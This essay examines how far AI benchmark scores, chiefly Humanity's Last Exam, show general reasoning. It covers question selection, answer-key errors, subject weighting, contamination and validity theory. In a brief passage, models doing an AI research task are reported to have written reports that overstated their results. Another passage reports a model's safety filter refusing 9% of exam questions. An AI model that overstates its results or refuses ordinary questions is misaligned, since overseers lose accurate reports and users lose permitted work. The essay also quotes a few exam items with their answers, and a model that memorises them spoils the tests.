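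The real scores were lower still, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6% and o1 at 8.0%. They were above zero because models' answers vary between attempts and the rule for multiple-choice questions was looser. The HLE team acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Selection also makes later progress look faster. Suppose a new version of the imaginary model always answers the 200 uncertain questions correctly, along with 100 of the 300 that used to be impossible. Its score rises from 60% to 80% on the original 1,000 questions, and from 12.5% to 50% on the selected 400. Both results are accurate, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that the model had become four times as good. When a leading score on HLE rises from 8% to 55%, part of the increase is due to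 the filter having lowered the starting score.

The filter also favors models that were not used in it over models that were. If a second model also scored 60% on the 1,000 questions, but its strengths were unrelated to the first model's, it would still score 60% on the selected 400, which is 47.5 points more than the first. Real models share a lot of training text and tend to fail the same questions, so the true advantage is smaller. HLE's results suggest that it was small in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was not in the filter and scored 8.5% on the text questions, close to o1's 8.0% on the whole exam. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and scored only 7.8%. GPT-5's 25.3% therefore probably reflects better performance, and not just its absence from the filter.

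The comparison with people is much weaker. The Nature paper concludes that there is a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier", but it reports no human scores. The exam's organisers selected questions that models had failed, with no similar filter for people. Even if experts and models had been equally good across the 70,000 attempts, the experts would look better on the selected questions.

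It is also unclear who the human competitor would be. Each question's writer knows its answer, but nobody knows all the answers. On an exam with a hundred subjects of equal size, a specialist who could answer 90% of the questions in one subject and 5% of the rest would score about 6%, less than o1. The human frontier in this comparison is about a thousand people, each answering the questions they wrote.

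GPQA Diamond has the same problem with human scores. The outsiders whose answers helped to select its questions scored 22% on them, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the selection removed many of the questions they had got right. It also removed questions the experts had got wrong, which raised the experts' score to about 81%. When OpenAI later recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the same 198 questions, they scored about 70%. Whether a model has "passed the human level" on GPQA Diamond therefore depends on which expert score one uses, although current models are above both.

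### Tools, refusals and confidence

A model can get different scores on the same exam, depending on how it is prompted and how its answers are judged. HLE's standard instructions tell the model to give an explanation, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the final answer with the answer key, because a program that looked for identical text would reject 0.5 when the key has ½. Scale Labs notes that a different judge or prompt can change the result in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number has to be.

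The top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Claude Fable 5 first, with 55.5%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, scored 56.8% in the company's own tests, according to the summary *Humanity's Last Exam*. The same model scored 64.7% when it could use a search engine and run code. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE, and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers and mark those wrong. The extra eight points could come from calculation or from looking things up, and the total score doesn't separate the two.

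Safety filters also affect scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on HLE. On GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the pair scored 93.2%, the second-best result. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.6%, a difference of about 75 of the 198 questions. The higher score is better evidence of what Anthropic's models know, but the lower one better indicates what a chemist would get from Fable 5 alone.

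Testers also score how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They group its answers by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and take the root mean square of the differences. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 10% of the time has an error of 80 points. GPT-4o's error was 89 points and GPT-5's was 50, so both stated far more confidence than their accuracy justified. The leader on the Scale Labs board has an error of 39 points.

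### Mathematics as two-fifths of the exam

HLE reports one percentage over all 2,500 questions, so each subject counts in proportion to how many of its questions the organisers accepted. For each of the eight categories, the table shows the approximate number of questions and how much the overall score rises when a model gains ten points in that category alone.

| Category | Share | Questions | Effect of a ten-point gain |
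|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 1,025 | 4.1 |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 275 | 1.1 |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 250 | 1.0 |
| Physics | 9% | 225 | 0.9 |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 225 | 0.9 |
| Other | 9% | 225 | 0.9 |
| Chemistry | 7% | 175 | 0.7 |
| Engineering | 4% | 100 | 0.4 |

Suppose one model scores 80% in mathematics and 40% in everything else, and another scores 50% in every category. If mathematics has a weight of 41%, the first model gets 0.41 × 80 + 0.59 × 40 = 56.4% overall and wins by 6.4 points. If the eight categories counted equally, the same answers would give it (80 + 7 × 40)/8 = 45%, and it would lose by five points. The models tie when mathematics has a weight of 25%, and the first wins at any higher weight.

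The HLE team defend the emphasis on mathematics by arguing that it tests deep reasoning useful in many academic fields. The training experiments only partly support this claim about transfer, since practice in mathematics helped some subjects a good deal and others hardly at all. The emphasis is probably also practical, because mathematicians can easily write hard problems with one short answer that a machine can check, something historians usually can't do.

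With equal weights, the total also depends on how the exam divides subjects into categories. HLE puts biology and medicine together but keeps physics and chemistry apart, and it has a single category for all of history, law, linguistics and economics. Splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and analysis would give it three shares of the total instead of one. Giving small categories equal weight makes the total only slightly less reliable. For a model that is right about half the time, the standard error is 1.0 point for the usual total and 1.2 points with equal weights. Scores for individual categories are much less certain. In engineering, which has only 100 questions, the standard error is five points.

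Other exams have similar imbalances. Professional law supplies about 1,500 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU's main test set, while the smallest subjects, such as college chemistry, have 100 each. In a simple average over questions, law therefore counts fifteen times as much as chemistry. Some testers average over subjects instead, which can give a different total. SuperGPQA covers 285 disciplines, but science and engineering account for 67% of its questions, and sociology has 143. A long list of subjects shows that an exam samples many fields, but readers need the question counts to know how much each subject affects the score.

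### Wrong answers in the key

If every model fails a question, the question may be hard or its official answer may be wrong. The filter keeps both kinds, so the share of questions with wrong answers rises. Suppose 5% of HLE's 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and treat each attempt as a separate question. Nearly all of these 3,500 questions would pass the filter, because a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong. They would then make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers.

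The reviewers could not catch every error. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the Nature paper, they did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Their main job was to check that a question followed the guidelines.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using its agents and human reviewers, it concluded that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted with published research. The human reviewers checked a sample of 150 questions, for which 3.7 points is one standard error, so a 95% range would run from about 22% to 37%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* linked the result to the short time the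 exam's own reviewers had spent on each question.

One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a reactive solid, so it may be neither noble nor a gas, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Whichever side is right, a model could get all of these facts right and still be marked wrong on the question.

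The HLE team then arranged their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts considered each question, and its original author could reply. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When the team counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Most of the dispute therefore seems to be about how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong.

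Both rules have some merit. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed and that confirmed the official answer, so a single objection would have counted unfairly against the question. But question writers have a reason to defend questions that may have earned them money and co-authorship of a paper. Some answers also rest on a contributor's own unpublished experiments, which outsiders cannot check. The HLE team included such questions on purpose to test knowledge that is not on the internet.

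The 18% covers only the fields that FutureHouse had criticised. For the whole public set, the team estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%. They asked students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and repeated the exercise on a new sample. Each sample had 200 questions according to the Nature paper, or 300 according to the preprint. If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 85%. A model with the leaderboard's 54.8% would have answered about 65% of the sound questions correctly, assuming it never gave the same wrong answer as the key.

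A much larger check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, several models attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked faulty but repairable, two independent groups proposed corrections, and the team's experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The team could not settle the other 689.

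Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so it does not follow that only 27% of HLE was sound. The published results allow a rough estimate of how many repairs changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 points across all the text questions, and by 38.04 points on those with such changes. If its score on the rest stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the text questions. The results for four of the other six models in the same table give almost exactly the same figure. Some of these changes only corrected formulas or notation, but the estimate is still well above 15.4%.

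One repaired question was about a method for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts the next words and a large model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what fraction of the drafted words the large model should accept if the two models are identical. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because different computer operations can round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the mathematics.

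| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 |

Zhai and colleagues describe the overall gain as 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek's is larger. The repairs raised every score but left the models in the same order, apart from separating two that had been tied. Errors in the answer key therefore seem to undermine claims about how much of the exam a model can answer more than claims about which model is ahead. The gaps between models did change, with GPT-5.2 going from seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro to five. The models also looked less overconfident, because confident correct answers were no longer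 marked wrong.

All the team members work for Alibaba, and several are in the group that builds the Qwen models, one of which is in the table. They could have favoured Qwen, even unintentionally, by noticing a faulty answer key more readily when Qwen disagreed with it. There is no sign of this in the results, where Qwen's gain was the third smallest of the seven. A subtler bias would raise every model's score if the checkers looked hardest at questions where several models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and sometimes wrongly accepted that answer.

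GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the questions with a corrected question or answer but, by the same arithmetic as before, only about 40% on the rest. One possible explanation is that the repairs leaned towards the answers models already gave. Another is that the filter let in many easy questions because their keys were wrong, so the corrected questions were easier. The uncorrected questions also include the 689 unsettled ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys that would lower the score. Experts who have not seen any model's answers could separate these explanations by solving a sample of the repaired questions.

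The errors vary by subject, but it is hard to say where they are worst because Zhai and colleagues give percentages only for questions that did not pass the first check. Among those questions, they judged 37% of the official answers in mathematics to be wrong, and 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering, the humanities and the "other" category, fewer than 30% of the answers were clearly right, but most of the rest were undecided rather than wrong. Computer science and chemistry had the largest shares of valid answers, at 65% and 67%.

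Part of that pattern arises because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on an answer. Engineering, the humanities and the "other" category make up 550 questions, about 22% of HLE, and the team classed any of these that failed the first check as unsettled without attempting a repair. The low number of proven errors in the humanities is therefore not evidence that the answer key is better there. Dropping the 689 unsettled questions would probably tilt the exam even further towards mathematics and science.

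The original organisers have also been correcting the exam, in a version called HLE-Rolling. On 17 September 2026 they released an update after a year of internal checks and outside feedback. According to Scale Labs, the update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions tend to lower them, so results on HLE-Rolling cannot be compared with older models' results on the original 2,500 questions. Artificial Analysis avoided that problem in October by moving to the fixed 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, which count for 10% of its overall index.

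## What an exam score can show about general reasoning

Suppose a model scores 70% on a broad exam whose answer key contains no mistakes. The score describes how the model did on those questions. Anyone who concludes that the model reasons generally is going well beyond them, and needs evidence that the score measures general reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Testing specialists distinguish several kinds:

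- Content validity means that the questions represent the whole subject. A chemistry exam with no organic chemistry lacks it.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. A new test of deduction should rank models much as older ones do.
- Discriminant validity means that scores do not agree too closely with tests of other abilities. If a reasoning test ranks models exactly as a vocabulary quiz does, it may only measure knowledge.
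- Criterion validity means that scores match an outcome people care about for its own sake, such as how well newly qualified doctors treat their patients.

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain that specialists now treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score, not of the test itself. They compare exams to the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors still find it useful for monitoring cancer after treatment, but most no longer recommend it for screening, partly because the level often rises in men without cancer. Similarly, an exam could be good for comparing models in chemistry but poor evidence of general reasoning.

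Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives the best-known method for checking such a use. The tester states the intended conclusion, lists every inference between the score and that conclusion, and looks for evidence on the most doubtful ones. Kane's own list runs from the performance to the score, then to the whole range of the test, to real life and finally to a decision. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) applies the method to language models and includes an inference about which capabilities explain the result. For the step from "scored 70%" to "reasons generally", four inferences matter most:

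1. The model reached its right answers by sound means.
2. The sampled questions stand for the subjects they come from.
3. Those subjects stand for other subjects and for open-ended work.
4. One ability explains the success.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) borrows Kane's comparison of inferences to the spans of a bridge, which no one can cross if one span fails. If each of the four inferences had an independent 80% chance of being correct, there would be a 41% chance that all four were correct. A more modest conclusion, such as "this model is better at exam chemistry than that one", needs fewer inferences.

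### Right answers without sound reasoning

Guessing is the simplest way to be right without reasoning. If a model scores 70% on a four-choice exam by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, one in seven of its right answers is a lucky guess. Guessing helps much less on HLE because most of its questions aren't multiple choice. A model that knows half the answers on HLE gains at most 2.4 points from blind guesses.

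Answer options can also contain clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Exam | Expected from guessing | Options alone, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro has more answer options per question than MMLU, which should make guessing harder, but the small model scored slightly higher on it. A language model wrote many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options are easier to tell apart from right ones.

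These figures measure how much the options reveal about the answer, which may be more than leading models use. The small model was trained on other questions from the same exams, and without that training it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) also found that most models beat chance from the options alone on many benchmarks, but some did worse than chance because the clues pointed to wrong answers. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models are much more accurate on questions they can answer from the options alone. They may be using the clues, or those questions may be easier.

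Removing the answer options is a more direct test. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models the same medical questions with and without options. Small models trailed their larger counterparts by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 points without, so multiple choice had made the small models look better than they were. On hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues compared a model's multiple-choice results with a check of the answers it wrote without options. Agreement between the two was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. When a second model graded the written answers against the key, as HLE's judge does, its grades agreed with the check at 0.97 or more.

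Contamination is harder to rule out, because it affects written answers as well. If a model has memorised 10% of an exam and can work out half of the rest, it scores 55% instead of 50%. A model that can work out 90% of the rest gains only one point, from 90% to 91%. Contamination therefore helps weak models most and makes the gaps between models look smaller. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, warn that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. HLE's public questions have been online since early 2025, so any later model may have trained on them.

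Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders look for indirect signs that a model has memorised exam questions. *From Small to Large* showed models only the four options of a medical question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models recovered about 25% of the questions, and the models that recovered more also scored higher on the exam. Memorisation would explain this, but so would medical knowledge, since a doctor who saw the names of four heart drugs could make a fair guess at the question. The paper also notes that an easy question is easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Repeating the test on questions written after the models' training would help separate these explanations.

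Another check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new problems resembling those in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and think contamination is the likely reason. But scores can also fall because the new questions are slightly harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers followed the original procedure to rebuild ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. The drop was smaller for the newest models, although it should have been largest for them if years of work on the old photographs had caused it. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to small differences between the two sets of photographs.

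A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from HLE. Physicists and language models then searched each solution for its first false step. Of the 237 solutions, 154 ended in the right answer, and 24 of those contained an error. The models would therefore score 65% on answers alone and 55% if the working also had to be free of errors.

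That difference is uncertain. Any false claim in the working counted as an error, even if it did not affect the result, but a step that merely lacked support did not. The human and AI reviews disagreed in about a fifth of cases about whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author settled 16 of these 24 disagreements. Yeadon and colleagues had also removed multiple-choice and pure recall questions, so lucky guesses are probably more common in the full exam.

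*Reasoning Jury* (2026) points to a similar rate in competition mathematics. A panel of models judged another model's solutions and found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution with a right answer and 2.31 per solution with a wrong one. If the panel judged correctly, at most 17% of the solutions with right answers had a fatal defect. Small models do much worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

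*GRACE* (2026) reports that 49.5% of solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the supplied text still reached the right answer. To interpret an exam score, a reader needs a different figure, the share of right answers that came from flawed solutions. The two shares differed in the physics study, where 22% of the flawed solutions reached the right answer and 16% of the right answers came from flawed solutions.

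Most of a leading model's right answers on a short-answer exam probably come from reasoning without serious errors, unless the model has seen the questions before. This is much less safe to assume for a small model on a multiple-choice exam.

### From the questions to their subjects

Even sound answers to 200 physics questions are weak evidence of ability across physics if the questions are unusual. Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark makers choose what to include. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences, kept the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts review them.

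| What the makers of the benchmark did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Relied only on material that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
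| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) described a concept that researchers define in conflicting ways or don't define clearly. Benchmarks measured reasoning more often than any other concept (18.5% of benchmarks). These percentages are approximate because the review covers only conference papers, and two experts coding the same paper showed moderate agreement.

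Easily obtained test material can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because it bans calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

HLE's questions are not a random sample of expert knowledge either, because the organisers kept questions that models had failed. Adding more questions chosen the same way would not make the sample more representative. The leaderboard's margin of error, about two points, covers only chance variation in which questions were included, not the bias in how the organisers chose them. A score on a hundred questions drawn at random from a syllabus would have a standard error of about five points, but it would be an unbiased estimate of the score on the whole syllabus.

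A total score can also hide faulty questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that testers should publish every model's result on every question, so that anyone can check whether models that do well on the rest of an exam also tend to get a given question right. They did this for 567 MMLU questions and 66 models. On one question, success correlated at 0.84 with the score on all the others. On some others the correlation was close to zero or negative, and in two cases the better models did worse. A question with a correlation that low may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. MMLU-Pro had far fewer of these questions, which supports its makers' claim to have improved on MMLU.

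Publishing questions risks contamination, and some researchers want test data encrypted for that reason. Jiang and colleagues argue that secrecy widens the gap between those who own the data and everyone else, and that open results help outsiders detect contamination. Their argument is convincing for exams that are already public, but publishing a private exam would remove its main advantage. Its owners could still release each model's marks by question number and keep the wording secret. Outsiders could then find the questions on which better models do worse, but not why. Jiang and colleagues have collected more than 8 million results on over 225,000 questions from 64 benchmarks in a public archive called OpenEval.

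### From exam subjects to everything else

Shared benchmarks became common after the American defence research agency DARPA adopted them in the late 1980s. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, these benchmarks shifted attention from grand claims about general intelligence to specific problems, such as recognising handwritten digits. Researchers are now making such grand claims again, and they use benchmark scores to support them.

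Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. The rooms hold odd assortments of objects, and a door marked "everything else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in ImageNet and in GLUE, a set of language tests. Each is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons, but researchers treat success on it as progress towards general ability. Adding subjects makes the collection larger but not complete. In their view, a benchmark can properly measure only a well-specified task, so it can't properly measure ability at "everything".

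A sample can be informative without being complete. A pollster can estimate the views of a whole country from a thousand people because the pollster knows what the population is and can draw from it at random. A physics examiner can do something similar with a syllabus. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that call for reasoning, so nobody can draw a random sample of them.

A better reply to the objection by Raji and colleagues comes from later work on ImageNet. Models that did well on ImageNet scored much lower on other collections of photographs, but they usually ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which 16 models kept almost exactly the same order on other image-classification tasks. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere. Multi-subject exams probably work similarly,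 since scores on different benchmarks also correlate strongly. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a model with 70% on an exam can do 70% of everything, but it is weaker against the claim that this model will also beat one with 40% in most subjects the exam leaves out.

Open-ended work differs from an exam more than one set of photographs differs from another. An exam question comes with all its conditions stated and has a known answer. A researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking, choose which experiments to run and judge when the results are good enough, often over months.

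### Exam scores and research results

Because researchers wrote the exam, performance on research is a natural check on what its scores show. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had two models try to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Yet Claude Fable 5 leads Artificial Analysis's ranking on the original HLE. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better on the research task but still did not fully solve it.

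Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar finding in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. These results are new, and no exam score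 could be better evidence that the model can do mathematical research.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast. Someone else had already stated the mathematical problems, and a failed attempt did little harm. A model that makes progress on 9% of problems produces hundreds of results if it can try 4,000 of them, but a laboratory that needs one particular training method would get it from that model only 9% of the time. A proof checker can also reject a false proof, while no comparable check stops a model from exaggerating the outcome of an experiment. But the models differed too, and OpenAI's unreleased model might have done better than the other two on Epoch AI's task.

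*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* paper on HLE, says that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues support that caution. The October mathematics doesn't contradict it, because the evidence there is the mathematics itself rather than an exam score.

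Three research questions are too few to tell how closely exam scores correlate with research ability. Epoch AI's standard was also demanding, since the models had to match a method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have fallen short. A proper test of criterion validity would give dozens of models both the exam and a varied set of research projects, and would give human researchers the same projects. If HLE scores predicted project success even among models of similar overall ability, the exam would be a much better guide to research than anyone can now claim.

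### One ability behind the score

Even if the exam predicted success in other subjects and in research, it would still be unclear whether a single reasoning ability was responsible, because a general factor in the scores can also arise when developers improve many separate skills at once. Results on individual questions can show more than the overall score.

Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,000 questions from a test of simple deduction. In one, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to name what Emily is afraid of. Success shouldn't depend on which animal is the answer if the test measures only deduction, but the questions fell into three groups that largely followed the answer, such as "mouse" or "wolf". The models therefore differed partly in their tendency to name certain animals, perhaps because wolves are often feared in stories. Testing specialists call this construct-irrelevant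 variance, and it could not be seen in the total score.

The same kind of analysis found four main dimensions in MMLU-Pro. They corresponded to kinds of thinking more than to subjects:

- multi-step quantitative modelling
- recall with simple reasoning
- explaining concepts
- applying knowledge to a case

Jiang and colleagues then compared the dimensions with scores on GPQA and a set of olympiad mathematics problems. They expected the quantitative dimension to agree with both, and it broadly did. Recall and explaining concepts correlated only weakly with either exam. Two models could therefore both score 70% on MMLU-Pro, one mainly through calculation and the other mainly through recall. The analysis can't rule out a broader ability behind all four dimensions, because it used varimax rotation, which is designed to keep dimensions independent of one another. The descriptions of the dimensions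 are also tentative, because GPT-5 proposed their names and the researchers then revised them.

### Why the same exam says more about a person

People have good reason to draw broad conclusions from a human exam result. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly remember yesterday's patient, notice that a patient has left the room and count the cups on a table. Examiners don't test these abilities because nearly every candidate has them. A century of research on human test scores, along with everyday experience, supports the assumption that the ability to pass an exam and these basic abilities occur together in people.

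That evidence does not carry over to models. Cook and Hatala write that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners it was collected for. Models have combinations of abilities that no human candidate has. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, and some of the best models of 2026 still miscounted coffee mugs. Models' benchmark scores correlate strongly with each other, but most benchmarks leave out the same abilities that human exams do, so the correlations can't show whether high-scoring models have those abilities. Kearns adds that nothing in human populations corresponds to the effect of model size on scores.

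Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with other researchers that nobody should simply apply human tests to language models. Jiang and colleagues reply that building a test around human concerns doesn't make it flawed, because AI evaluation is meant to serve people. They instead fault test makers who don't make clear what they are measuring. Both points are compatible with using a medical exam to test a model's medical knowledge. But a hospital that wanted to rely on the model would also have to test abilities that exam writers take for granted, such as remembering what a patient said last week.
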